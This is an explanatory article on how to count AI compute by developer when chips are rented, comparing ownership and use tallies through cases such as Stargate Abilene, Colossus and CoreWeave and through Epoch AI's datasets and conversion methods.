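# How to attribute rented clusters when counting AI compute by developer

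## Who owns, rents and uses an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors, called AI chips, that share a fast network and work together to train AI models or run them for customers. The processing power they supply is called "compute". Researchers and policymakers count compute by company because a developer with more of it can run more experiments, train bigger models and serve more people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so anyone who counts compute by developer has to decide how to attribute chips that another company owns.

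Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas, is a large example of the problem. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion construction programme that involves OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centers, names Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The buildings have a separate owner. Crusoe (2025), the infrastructure company that built the campus, announced a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for it. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) names that venture as the owner of the data center.

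Two contracts tie these companies together. Under terms that the Financial Times reported in May 2025, and that the Deccan Chronicle repeated in *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, Oracle would lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Oracle thus rents the buildings and rents out the chips, which makes the word "tenant" ambiguous. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, described a campus wholly leased to one "hyperscaler tenant", a hyperscaler being one of the very largest data center companies. On the Financial Times' account, that tenant must be Oracle. People who track compute mean OpenAI when they refer to Abilene's tenant, while PFI describes the site as leased to both companies.

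Oracle and OpenAI each describe the Abilene site as their own. On an earnings call in September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, gave "our site in Abilene" as the training location for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. OpenAI calls it "our flagship Stargate site" in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Both descriptions are fair, but adding them together would count one cluster twice.

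### From chip maker to end customer

At least seven roles surround a cluster, and one company can hold several of them.

| Role | What a company in this role does | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs AI chips and sells them | Nvidia |
| Chip owner | Owns the AI hardware in the data center | Oracle |
| Building owner | Owns the data center and leases it out | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
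| Cloud operator | Runs the chips and sells access to them | Oracle |
| Reseller | Rents capacity from one company and rents it on to another | None known |
| Tenant | Rents computing capacity for its own work | OpenAI |
| End customer | Uses the tenant's models without renting chips | People and businesses that use OpenAI's products |

The chip owner is the hardest role to identify from a press release. The owner may not be the chip maker's direct customer, since Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, as Epoch AI notes in its work on ownership. The owner may not be the company that runs the cloud either. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that in most of its recent large AI contracts, the customer had either prepaid for the chips or bought them and supplied them to Oracle to run. The two arrangements totaled $75 billion, but Oracle didn't say how much fell under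 each, and the customer clearly owns the hardware only in the second. A statement that a cluster runs on Oracle's cloud is therefore good evidence that Oracle operates it, but weaker evidence that Oracle owns the chips.

A lease on a building is even weaker evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank unit, will own and operate (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI will be the tenant there, as Oracle is at Abilene. The lease alone does not determine who will own the Nvidia chips in the buildings, and the first capacity is not expected to open until 2028.

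Project names are no better than leases for identifying who owns or uses a cluster. Based on announcements from 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists SoftBank as the owner of the hardware at two of the seven US Stargate sites (Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio) and Oracle as the owner at the other five. In Abilene, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A headline about "Abilene" may therefore refer to a cluster that has nothing to do with OpenAI.

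Some AI compute is rented through resellers. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds, which are newer, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers. CoreWeave owns the chips it supplies this way, Microsoft is both a customer and a supplier, and a developer may be the final user, so all three companies could truthfully report the same capacity.

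Five American developers lead in compute, and they differ in how they own, rent and use clusters. OpenAI is the clearest example of a renter, with most of its rented compute coming from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and the rocket company SpaceX. It also planned to buy a large number of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which would make it a chip owner.

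Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which allots it a share of the company's chips without a rental contract. The rest go to Google's other products and to outside customers, including Anthropic. Meta Superintelligence Labs is in a similar position within Meta, whose chips also run the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta also rents chips under contracts signed since 2025 with Google, CoreWeave and others.

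SpaceX owns the two Colossus campuses near Memphis, and its subsidiary SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, probably had all of their capacity until spring 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) dates the change to May, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent a further 110,000 chips from October. SpaceXAI has also rented chips itself, training its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 chips in Oracle's cloud. A list of owners and a list of renters would therefore both include SpaceX, Google and Meta.

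### Chips, power and rental spending

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so trackers often have to work from power capacity or spending instead (Epoch AI, 2026). A total may therefore start from chips, power capacity or spending, and each needs its own conversion.

Chips are the most direct, but a bare number of them means little, because one model of chip can do several times the work of another. Trackers convert to H100-equivalents, or H100e, after Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

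H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak rate. "8-bit" refers to a compact number format that is precise enough for much AI work. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate for chips that don't support 8-bit. "Dense" means that the rate excludes a shortcut that skips zeros, for which chipmakers often advertise double the speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips are about 2.3 million H100e. The total for a fleet with several chip types is the sum of the H100e for each type. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene can perform 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second in total, or roughly 1.02 million H100e.

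That figure, dated November 1, 2026, is partly inference. Oracle had confirmed the delivery of six of the eight buildings in September, and Epoch AI inferred the dates of the last two from satellite images and the pace of the earlier buildings. The campus holds more than half as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 1.74 million H100e.

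Even a company's own chip count can be wrong. Crusoe wrote that each Abilene building would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, and Crusoe must have meant 50,000 chips. Epoch AI allows about 2,090 watts for each GB200 with its share of the servers and network. At that rate, 50,000 chips need about 105 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts that Epoch AI records per building, while 50,000 racks would need about 7.5 gigawatts.

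H100e is a fair unit for the size of a fleet but a poor one for its output, because the formula uses only the number of chips and their peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, networking and actual utilization. A chip running a language model must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Networking matters because a hundred thousand chips on one fast network can share a training run that would be difficult to split across the same chips at twenty sites. The formula also counts an idle chip the same as a busy one.

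Power is the second quantity, and companies quote it in several senses. IT power is the power available to the servers, network and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads. In March 2026, when two of Abilene's buildings were running, Epoch AI recorded 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, which is 40% more. The completed campus likewise appears as both 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. At Shackelford County, the next Stargate site in Texas, the developer's figure of 1.4 gigawatts is IT power, and Epoch AI estimates facility power at about 2 gigawatts.

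A third figure, lower than the other two, covers only the chips' power. Epoch AI's ownership estimates use this figure, based on thermal design power, which is roughly the most the chips draw over a sustained period. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws about twice as much. Comparing two totals in gigawatts therefore requires knowing which kind of power each one measures.

Converting megawatts to H100e also requires knowing the chips, because two developers with equal power can have very different amounts of compute. Abilene, which uses Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI estimates about 750 for Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses in large numbers.

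The third quantity is money. A tracker can convert a tenant's yearly rental spending into chips by dividing it by the hourly price of one H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year. At $2 an hour, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e. The estimate can be far off if the assumed price is wrong. Google's contract with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes to be Blackwells equivalent to around 280,000 H100e. That works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A tracker who knew only the payment and assumed $2 would credit Google with about 630,000 H100e, more than twice the 280,000 estimate. Spending also covers a whole period, so for a fast-growing company it gives a considerably different figure from the size of the fleet on a given date.

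### Ordered, sold, installed, in use

A chip passes through several stages, and a total depends on which stage the tracker counts. It counts as ordered once a buyer commits to purchasing it, though buyers do cancel and postpone orders. It counts as sold when its maker records the revenue, on delivery to the maker's direct customer, which may be a server manufacturer. It counts as installed when its owner has it in a data center with power and a network connection, ready for work. Trackers describe it as in use by a developer when it is available to that developer, even if it is idle.

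Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because installing them takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation. Newspapers reported Oracle's order of 400,000 chips for Abilene in May 2025. Oracle began delivering racks in June, according to OpenAI's *Five new Stargate sites*. Epoch AI dates full operation of the first building to late September and of the last two to around November 2026. A tracker who credited OpenAI with all 400,000 chips when the order was reported would have counted some of them almost a year and a half before they were running.

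"Delivered" can refer to at least three events. When Nvidia delivers hardware, it reaches a buyer who may still have to assemble the servers. When the developer of the Shackelford County site promises to deliver its first building in late 2026, it means handing over a finished building, which Epoch AI distinguishes from a data center in operation. When Oracle announced that it had delivered six Abilene buildings "to the customer", Epoch AI assumed that the chips were in place and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and does not operate the facility. That assumption seems right, but it is still an interpretation of the announcement.

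The term "utilization" is also ambiguous at the last stage. Oracle reported GPU utilization of 97.9% across its fleet for the quarter it discussed in September 2026. The figure appeared in a passage about renewals and resold capacity, so it most likely means the share of chips that customers had under contract. It would be implausibly high as the share of peak arithmetic that the chips performed.

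Even after settling the unit, the kind of power and the stage, we still have to decide whose total should include a rented chip. Oracle paid for the chips at Abilene, about a million H100e, and OpenAI trains its leading models there. If we count them only for Oracle, OpenAI appears to have none of that compute. If we count them only for OpenAI, Oracle's total leaves out its largest AI site. Counting them for both overstates the world total by about a million H100e.

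## Choosing what the count should measure

A tracker can handle a site like Abilene in four ways: credit the chip owner, credit the user, record both, or credit a developer only with capacity it procures and controls. Colossus 1 is useful for comparing them because its user changed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in May 2026 while its chips stayed where they were. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 280,000 H100e.

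### Owner, user or both

An ownership tally counts each chip under the company that owns it. The Colossus deal does not affect this count, because SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e on its two Colossus campuses in mid-2026, whoever was using them. Since every chip has one owner (or one set of joint owners), the entries add up to the world's stock. The tally is therefore a good way to find out who has paid for the AI buildout and who will still have chips when today's rental contracts end.

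A count by owner is misleading as a measure of what developers can do. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. Google appears to have about 5 million H100e for its Gemini models, but much of that runs other Google products or serves outside customers. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure excludes chips they rent in data centers abroad, and US export controls still allowed such rentals in early 2026. Chinese developers may therefore have had considerably more compute than 5% suggests.

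In a use tally, the tracker credits each chip to the developer that can use it for research, training or serving models. Colossus 1 counts toward Anthropic's total, which leaves SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100e, or less if we also subtract Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. This is the count to use for judging how large a model a lab could train or how many customers it could serve.

A tally by use doesn't show how secure a lab's access is, because a lab that owns its chips can have the same total as one whose lease ends next year. The totals for a few labs also don't add up to a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

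A tracker can also record both, listing each site's owner and user with dates. Colossus 1 then appears once, with SpaceX as owner throughout and a new user from May. Readers can use these records to count compute by owner or by user, and to see which labs depend on which cloud companies. But some records will list an owner and no user. Others will list two users without giving each one's share, so a reader who adds up sites by user will have to guess the split or count the same chips twice.

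The strictest option is to count only the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic "directly procure and control", as Epoch AI puts it. This would exclude cloud-hosted inference, in which a cloud company runs a developer's trained model on its own service and sells access to it. The developer earns money from those chips but may be unable to move them to research. Leaving them out gives a better idea of how much research a lab could do if it made research its only priority, but understates the hardware that runs the lab's models for the public. Epoch AI estimates that the choice could change its totals for the two labs by around 10–25%.

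This rule is hard to apply. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on Amazon's service, so it arguably procures them, but it may not control them. Google DeepMind doesn't procure chips in the ordinary sense, because Google allots them, so a literal reading would credit one of the world's best-supplied labs with no chips. A tracker who adopts the rule has to decide what counts as procurement inside a company, and whether paying for a chip is enough without the power to reassign it.

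### Epoch AI's four datasets

Epoch AI has used different conventions in different datasets, so two of its figures for the same company can differ widely without either being wrong.

GPU Clusters is the oldest of the four. Its Owner field lists the entity that owns the hardware, which Epoch AI notes may differ from the building's owner or a company with a long-term rental. The Users field lists any significant entities known to use the machine, often just the owner. Machines that the public can rent may be marked "Cloud" in that field, which is of little help in counting by developer because it doesn't identify who rents them. Both fields have entries in 284 of the 482 records. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems, which probably accounts for many of the blanks.

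Each record describes a cluster at one point in time, typically when it first became operational. Epoch AI adds a new record if an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or changes most of the chips. A new tenant meets neither condition, so a deal like the one at Colossus 1 would not produce a new record, and the list of users could easily become outdated.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the dataset covered 10–20% of GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025. To qualify, a cluster generally needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest one known when it opened. Coverage varied from 43% for Meta to zero for Apple, and was below 4% for Google's TPUs. These percentages are themselves unreliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the dataset, gives 10% for Amazon's cloud business in its summary,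 but its company-by-company table shows none of Amazon's H100s.

Pilz and colleagues chose not to analyse individual companies because of these gaps, which also make the dataset unsuitable for totalling a developer's compute. They did sort clusters by type of owner, and found that companies' share of performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They note that governments and universities can still rent time on machines that companies own. Public access to compute may therefore have fallen less than the public sector's share of ownership.

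AI Data Centers also records both sides, in more detail. For each site, Epoch AI lists an Owner (whoever owns the AI hardware) and Users (the AI labs that use the compute). It names an owner in 86 of 96 site records and users in 71, so at least 15 sites have a known owner and no known user. A separate table lists batches of chips by date, with fields for the owner and users of each batch, which is the right structure for a site that changes hands or fills up in stages. The gap is wider in that table, where 218 of 248 batches have a named owner and only 161 have a named user. Epoch AI explains that rental arrangements for individual data centers are often secret.

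Epoch AI estimates that the AI Data Centers dataset covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and nearly all opened in 2024 or later or are still under construction. The dataset's total for the compute a lab uses is therefore only partial, and the missing share probably differs from lab to lab.

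Site names in AI Data Centers cannot replace the two fields. Epoch AI names one campus after its user ("OpenAI Stargate Abilene") and another after both its user and its owner ("Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle"). It also treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Tenants can differ between buildings, so a single entry may contain chips for several labs.

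*AI Chip Owners*, which Epoch AI launched in April 2026, counts chips only by who owns them. When a lab uses compute from a cloud company, that compute is counted as the cloud company's. The dataset divides all leading AI chips sold among the five US hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI, Chinese customers as a group, and others. The "other" group has roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. The dataset assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon, including the hundreds of thousands that Amazon installed for Anthropic.

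AI Chip Users followed in September 2026 and counts compute by who uses it. Epoch AI credits a lab with the compute it rents or its parent company allots to it for research, training and inference. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it tries to exclude chips that the parent rents out or uses for its core business, such as choosing advertisements. It includes chips used for cloud-hosted inference in Anthropic's count but not in OpenAI's, because the two companies account for them differently.

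Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and a company's absence from this list is not evidence that it has little compute. Epoch AI would in principle include the leading Chinese labs, but says it left them out because it is more familiar with the American industry. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models of their own, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute those efforts have.

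Subtracting a lab's figure in AI Chip Users from its supplier's figure in AI Chip Owners would overstate the supplier's own use. Most of the ownership figures count chips sold, while the use figures count chips running, so the difference would include chips that have been sold but are not yet running.

The three datasets aren't independent. Epoch AI uses AI Chip Owners to infer which chips a data center probably contains, and uses AI Data Centers to estimate what xAI owns. AI Chip Users draws on both. An error about an owner can therefore spread to all three, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

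### What "control" means

Epoch AI writes that its ownership count aims to describe "which companies control the world's AI compute". Yet in AI Chip Users, it discusses whether labs have "operational control" of chips they rent. The word "control" thus supports crediting the cloud company in the ownership count and the lab in AI Chip Users.

There is a good case that the owner controls a rented cluster. SpaceX decided in 2026 that Colossus 1 would serve Anthropic instead of SpaceX's own lab, and no tenant could have made that decision. When a contract ends, the owner keeps the chips and can refuse to renew, raise the price or choose another customer. This matters more when chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimated that hourly GPU prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a lab that lost a large lease then would have struggled to replace it cheaply.

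The argument for counting rented chips toward the tenant is that the tenant decides what they do. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024 (Epoch AI infers both splits from reported figures). It made that change on hardware owned almost entirely by other companies. The tenant's decisions matter far more than the owner's for predicting whether a lab will train a bigger model this year.

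The owner's power to refuse renewal matters less the longer the contract runs. Epoch AI cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that five-year contracts are typical. In a separate estimate of SpaceX's costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips lose their accounting value over six years. On those numbers, a tenant that rents new chips has them for five of those six years, and the owner gets them back when much better ones are on sale. Refusing to renew would still hurt the tenant, but the tenant would be losing access to old hardware.

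Some owners also depend heavily on their tenants. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave could decline to renew with either, but it would then need another buyer for a very large amount of capacity. Google is in a much stronger position because it can use returned chips in its own products.

The company that operates the machines may have the most direct control, since it could cut off a tenant in the middle of a contract, whatever the legal consequences. The operator isn't always the owner. Oracle, for example, runs some chips that its customers bought and supplied, and a count by ownership would credit those chips to the customers.

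"Control" is therefore a poor one-word description of an ownership tally. It fits Google's use of its own chips well but fits Oracle's position at Abilene badly, because Oracle has leased the computing power there to OpenAI. Epoch AI's rule, which credits the cloud company with the chips it rents out, is clear without the word. Writers who use the figures would do better to say that a company "owns" chips or "has the use of" them. The possessive is ambiguous too, since "Google's compute" in AI Chip Owners means chips that Google owns, while "OpenAI's compute" in Epoch AI's essay on frontier labs means chips that OpenAI rents.

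### Counts by other trackers

Few other trackers publish a rule clear enough to compare with Epoch AI's. The best-known figures come from Omdia, a technology research firm that estimates how many Nvidia chips each company buys. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and Meta bought about 224,000 (Fortune, 2024). It based its estimate on capital spending, server shipments, and information from vendors and sales channels, according to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*.

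Omdia credits the buyer, which for rented clusters usually gives the same answer as crediting the owner. It counts the chips that Microsoft bought to serve OpenAI as Microsoft's and credits OpenAI with none. As heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes, it is unclear how many of the 485,000 chips were for Microsoft's own use. Grouping buyers can also obscure a developer's total. The list that Data Center Dynamics published gives a single figure of about 200,000 for xAI and the carmaker Tesla combined.

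Omdia's figures also don't cover a company's whole fleet, because they omit chips bought in earlier years and this set includes only one generation of Nvidia chips, Hopper. Google came last among the big technology companies in Data Center Dynamics' account, with 169,000 Hopper chips, even though it probably owns more AI compute than anyone else. Most of that compute is in TPUs, which the figures leave out. Epoch AI uses Omdia's estimates as one input to AI Chip Owners, but adds other years and other chips.

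Pilz and colleagues gathered public estimates of the chips that eight large companies held at the end of 2024. The eight include Microsoft, CoreWeave and Apple, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so a ranking of AI developers based on these estimates would leave out the two biggest renters.

The published rule of Top500, the long-running ranking of supercomputers, is of little use here. Top500 ranks individual machines by their speed at solving linear equations, and owners choose whether to submit them. Cloud companies have little reason to tie up valuable machines for the test. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI work needs. Pilz and colleagues note that Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Top500 scores, even though Eagle's peak 8-bit speed is almost seven times higher.

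SemiAnalysis sells more detailed data, which may well record both owners and tenants. It advertises a data center tracker that includes lease structures and "the end customer behind each megawatt". Its *Datacenter Industry Model* counts installed chips by operator, while its *Accelerator Industry Model* counts them by customer. CoreWeave is among the customers in the second model, so "customer" there must include companies that buy chips to rent them out. Pilz and colleagues found that commercial databases like these usually don't disclose their methods. A subscriber would need to find out which company SemiAnalysis credits with a rented cluster before comparing its figures with Epoch AI's.

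### Which count to use

The table gives the convention that fits each question, with the closest public source.

| Question | Convention | Closest source | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has paid for AI chips, and who keeps them when leases end? | Ownership tally | AI Chip Owners | Most figures include chips sold but not yet running |
| How much compute does a lab have for training and serving models? | Use tally | AI Chip Users | Covers five American labs |
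| How much compute could a lab move to research? | Capacity that the lab procures and controls | AI Chip Users, after removing cloud-hosted inference | Epoch AI already leaves it out for OpenAI but not for Anthropic |
| Who owns a particular site, and who rents it? | Record both | AI Data Centers, or GPU Clusters for older sites | Many records name no user, and shared sites may lack a split |
| How much compute can a country's developers use? | Use tally that includes chips rented abroad | None of these datasets | Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out foreign rentals |
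| Who bought the most Nvidia chips in a given year? | Purchases by buyer | Omdia | Leaves out earlier purchases and other makers' chips |

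## Recording who owns the chips

An ownership tally has to assign every AI chip to an owner, but companies rarely publish what they buy. In AI Chip Owners, Epoch AI therefore divides Nvidia's sales among the five US hyperscalers and estimates the sizes of CoreWeave's and xAI's fleets from evidence about their data centers.

### Dividing up a chip maker's sales

The top-down method starts with an estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold each quarter, which Epoch AI derives mainly from Nvidia's revenue and average prices. It then excludes models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, because American hyperscalers have no reason to buy them, and splits the rest among buyers.

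Nvidia's earnings statements report how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. For most quarters from late 2024 to mid-2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed "slightly over 50%" to its top five customers, a group that includes Meta. The share is about the same but covers one more very large buyer, so the cloud providers' share had fallen.

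Analysts have estimated how that share divides among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. Omdia's chip counts for 2024 imply similar proportions. Epoch AI averages the two sets, rounds them, and divides by 0.88. It does this because data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue and hyperscalers presumably don't buy its gaming cards. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes about 21% of data center revenue.

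These estimates mostly describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Epoch AI updates them using capital spending, the money companies put into equipment and buildings. It raises Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI buildout, which seems unlikely. It also adjusts the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to fit Nvidia's statements.

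| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share adopted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% |

Oracle's row has the least support because its 2024 figure comes from Omdia alone. Epoch AI checks the 2025 figure against Abilene, Oracle's largest project. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to Abilene, but the check would also pass if Oracle's true share were a few points higher or lower.

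A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because large buyers get discounts. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis as reporting that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Let h be the hyperscalers' share of the market and d their discount. The average price is then the full price × (1 − h × d), while a hyperscaler pays the full price × (1 − d). Dividing one by the other gives the correction:

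chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose neoclouds pay $40,000 for a chip and hyperscalers pay $36,000, with each group buying half the chips. A tracker who divides $38 billion of hyperscaler spending by the average price of $38,000 gets one million chips, but the hyperscalers bought about 1.056 million. The other buyers must have received correspondingly fewer chips than the average price implies, or the total would exceed Nvidia's sales.

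In this formula, h is a share of chips and Nvidia reports shares of revenue, but substituting one for the other changes the result by less than half a percent. The choice of revenue share matters far more, since moving Meta from 11% to 13% raises its count by 18%, several times the effect of the discount.

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a 90% interval. An error in Nvidia's total sales would move every hyperscaler's estimate in the same direction. Two companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when one very probably owns more Nvidia compute than the other.

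Nvidia compute that Epoch AI can't assign stays in the "Other" group. Neoclouds besides CoreWeave may own most of it. Some belongs to projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. The group also includes Tesla, which reported having 120,000 H100e of its own in September 2025. Errors in Epoch AI's estimates for other companies also affect the size of the group. For example, if Epoch AI has set Amazon's share too low, Amazon's missing chips are in "Other".

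Smuggling creates a further problem, because the buyer in Nvidia's sales records may no longer have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It counts these chips separately and assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

The top-down method has much less data to draw on for AMD, the smaller rival whose chips Meta and Microsoft buy in quantity. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI treats both figures as high-end estimates and uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share in 2025.

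### Building up CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave discloses enough for a tracker to work from the bottom up. In a March 2025 filing for its stock market listing, it reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts during 2024, or 1,472 watts per added GPU.

That ratio, 1,472 watts per chip, is close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates an H100 needs, based on server specifications and including its share of the server and other IT equipment. This suggests that nearly all the new chips were H100s or the similar H200s, and that CoreWeave's megawatt figures refer to IT power. Epoch AI applies the same ratio to 2023, assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its older chips that year, and estimates that it added about 44,200 H100s. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's total at the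 end of 2024 at about 249,000 chips.

For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts in December, so Epoch AI has to infer which chips filled the additional 490 megawatts. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay. Epoch AI shortens that delay from one quarter at the start of the year to about five weeks at the end. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, it allows 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 per B300. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, bringing its deployed fleet to roughly 497,000, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

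The interval of about 3% on either side looks too narrow. It covers uncertainty about Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power each chip needs, but not the possibility that CoreWeave's purchases differed from that mix. A hundred megawatts can power about 68,000 H100e if the chips are H200s and about 120,000 if they are B200s. If newer chips made up a modestly larger share of CoreWeave's purchases than of Nvidia's sales, CoreWeave's true total would be above the interval.

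CoreWeave also owned chips that were waiting for power at the end of the year, and an ownership tally should include them. Epoch AI estimates from the company's spending plans that CoreWeave would add 145–200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and had already bought the chips for about 40% of that. Including these chips brings the fleet to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. A tally of operational compute should use the 781,000 figure.

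Epoch AI describes the waiting chips as "79,000 GPUs", which can't be right, because its two totals differ by only 23,000. The number makes sense as H100 equivalents (H100e). Forty percent of 145–200 megawatts can power about 27,000 to 37,000 Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is roughly 68,000 to 93,000 H100e.

CoreWeave's revenue provides a partly independent check on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's fleet. Epoch AI assumes that customers rent 80% of the capacity, at $2 an hour for the older chips and $3 for the newer ones. At those rates, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual $5.1 billion. A second check, against Abilene, now looks weaker. Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by 864 H100e per megawatt, its ratio for Abilene at the time, and got 734,000 H100e. Its later figures for the completed campus give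 about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, which would put CoreWeave above one million. That is too high for a fleet in which about half the chips are older models, so Abilene is a poor benchmark for CoreWeave under either ratio.

Epoch AI also estimates xAI's compute from the bottom up, using the capacity of xAI's two Colossus campuses, and gets about 550,000 H100e for the end of 2025. Estimates based on working data centers tend to miss chips that a company has bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI adds one batch of B200s that reached Colossus 2 shortly before they started running, but any other uninstalled chips would fall under "Other" until they came online.

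### Joint ventures and loans

Some clusters have several owners. xAI shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, and Meta's upcoming Hyperion data center will also have joint owners. Epoch AI credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI "for simplicity". It says it attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and it advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

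The alternative would be to split the chips by financial stake. If investors held 80% of a venture, the technology company would be credited with 20% of its chips. That would better show who paid for the buildout, but it would spread compute among investment funds that have no AI business and usually no say in what the chips do. Epoch AI's shortcut is sensible for a count meant to show where compute sits in the industry, provided readers don't take it as evidence of who financed the site.

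A tracker also needs to check what a joint venture owns. At Abilene, Crusoe's joint venture owns only the buildings, so there are no chips to split between the partners. News reports about jointly owned "data centers" often leave unclear whether the venture owns the chips or only the buildings.

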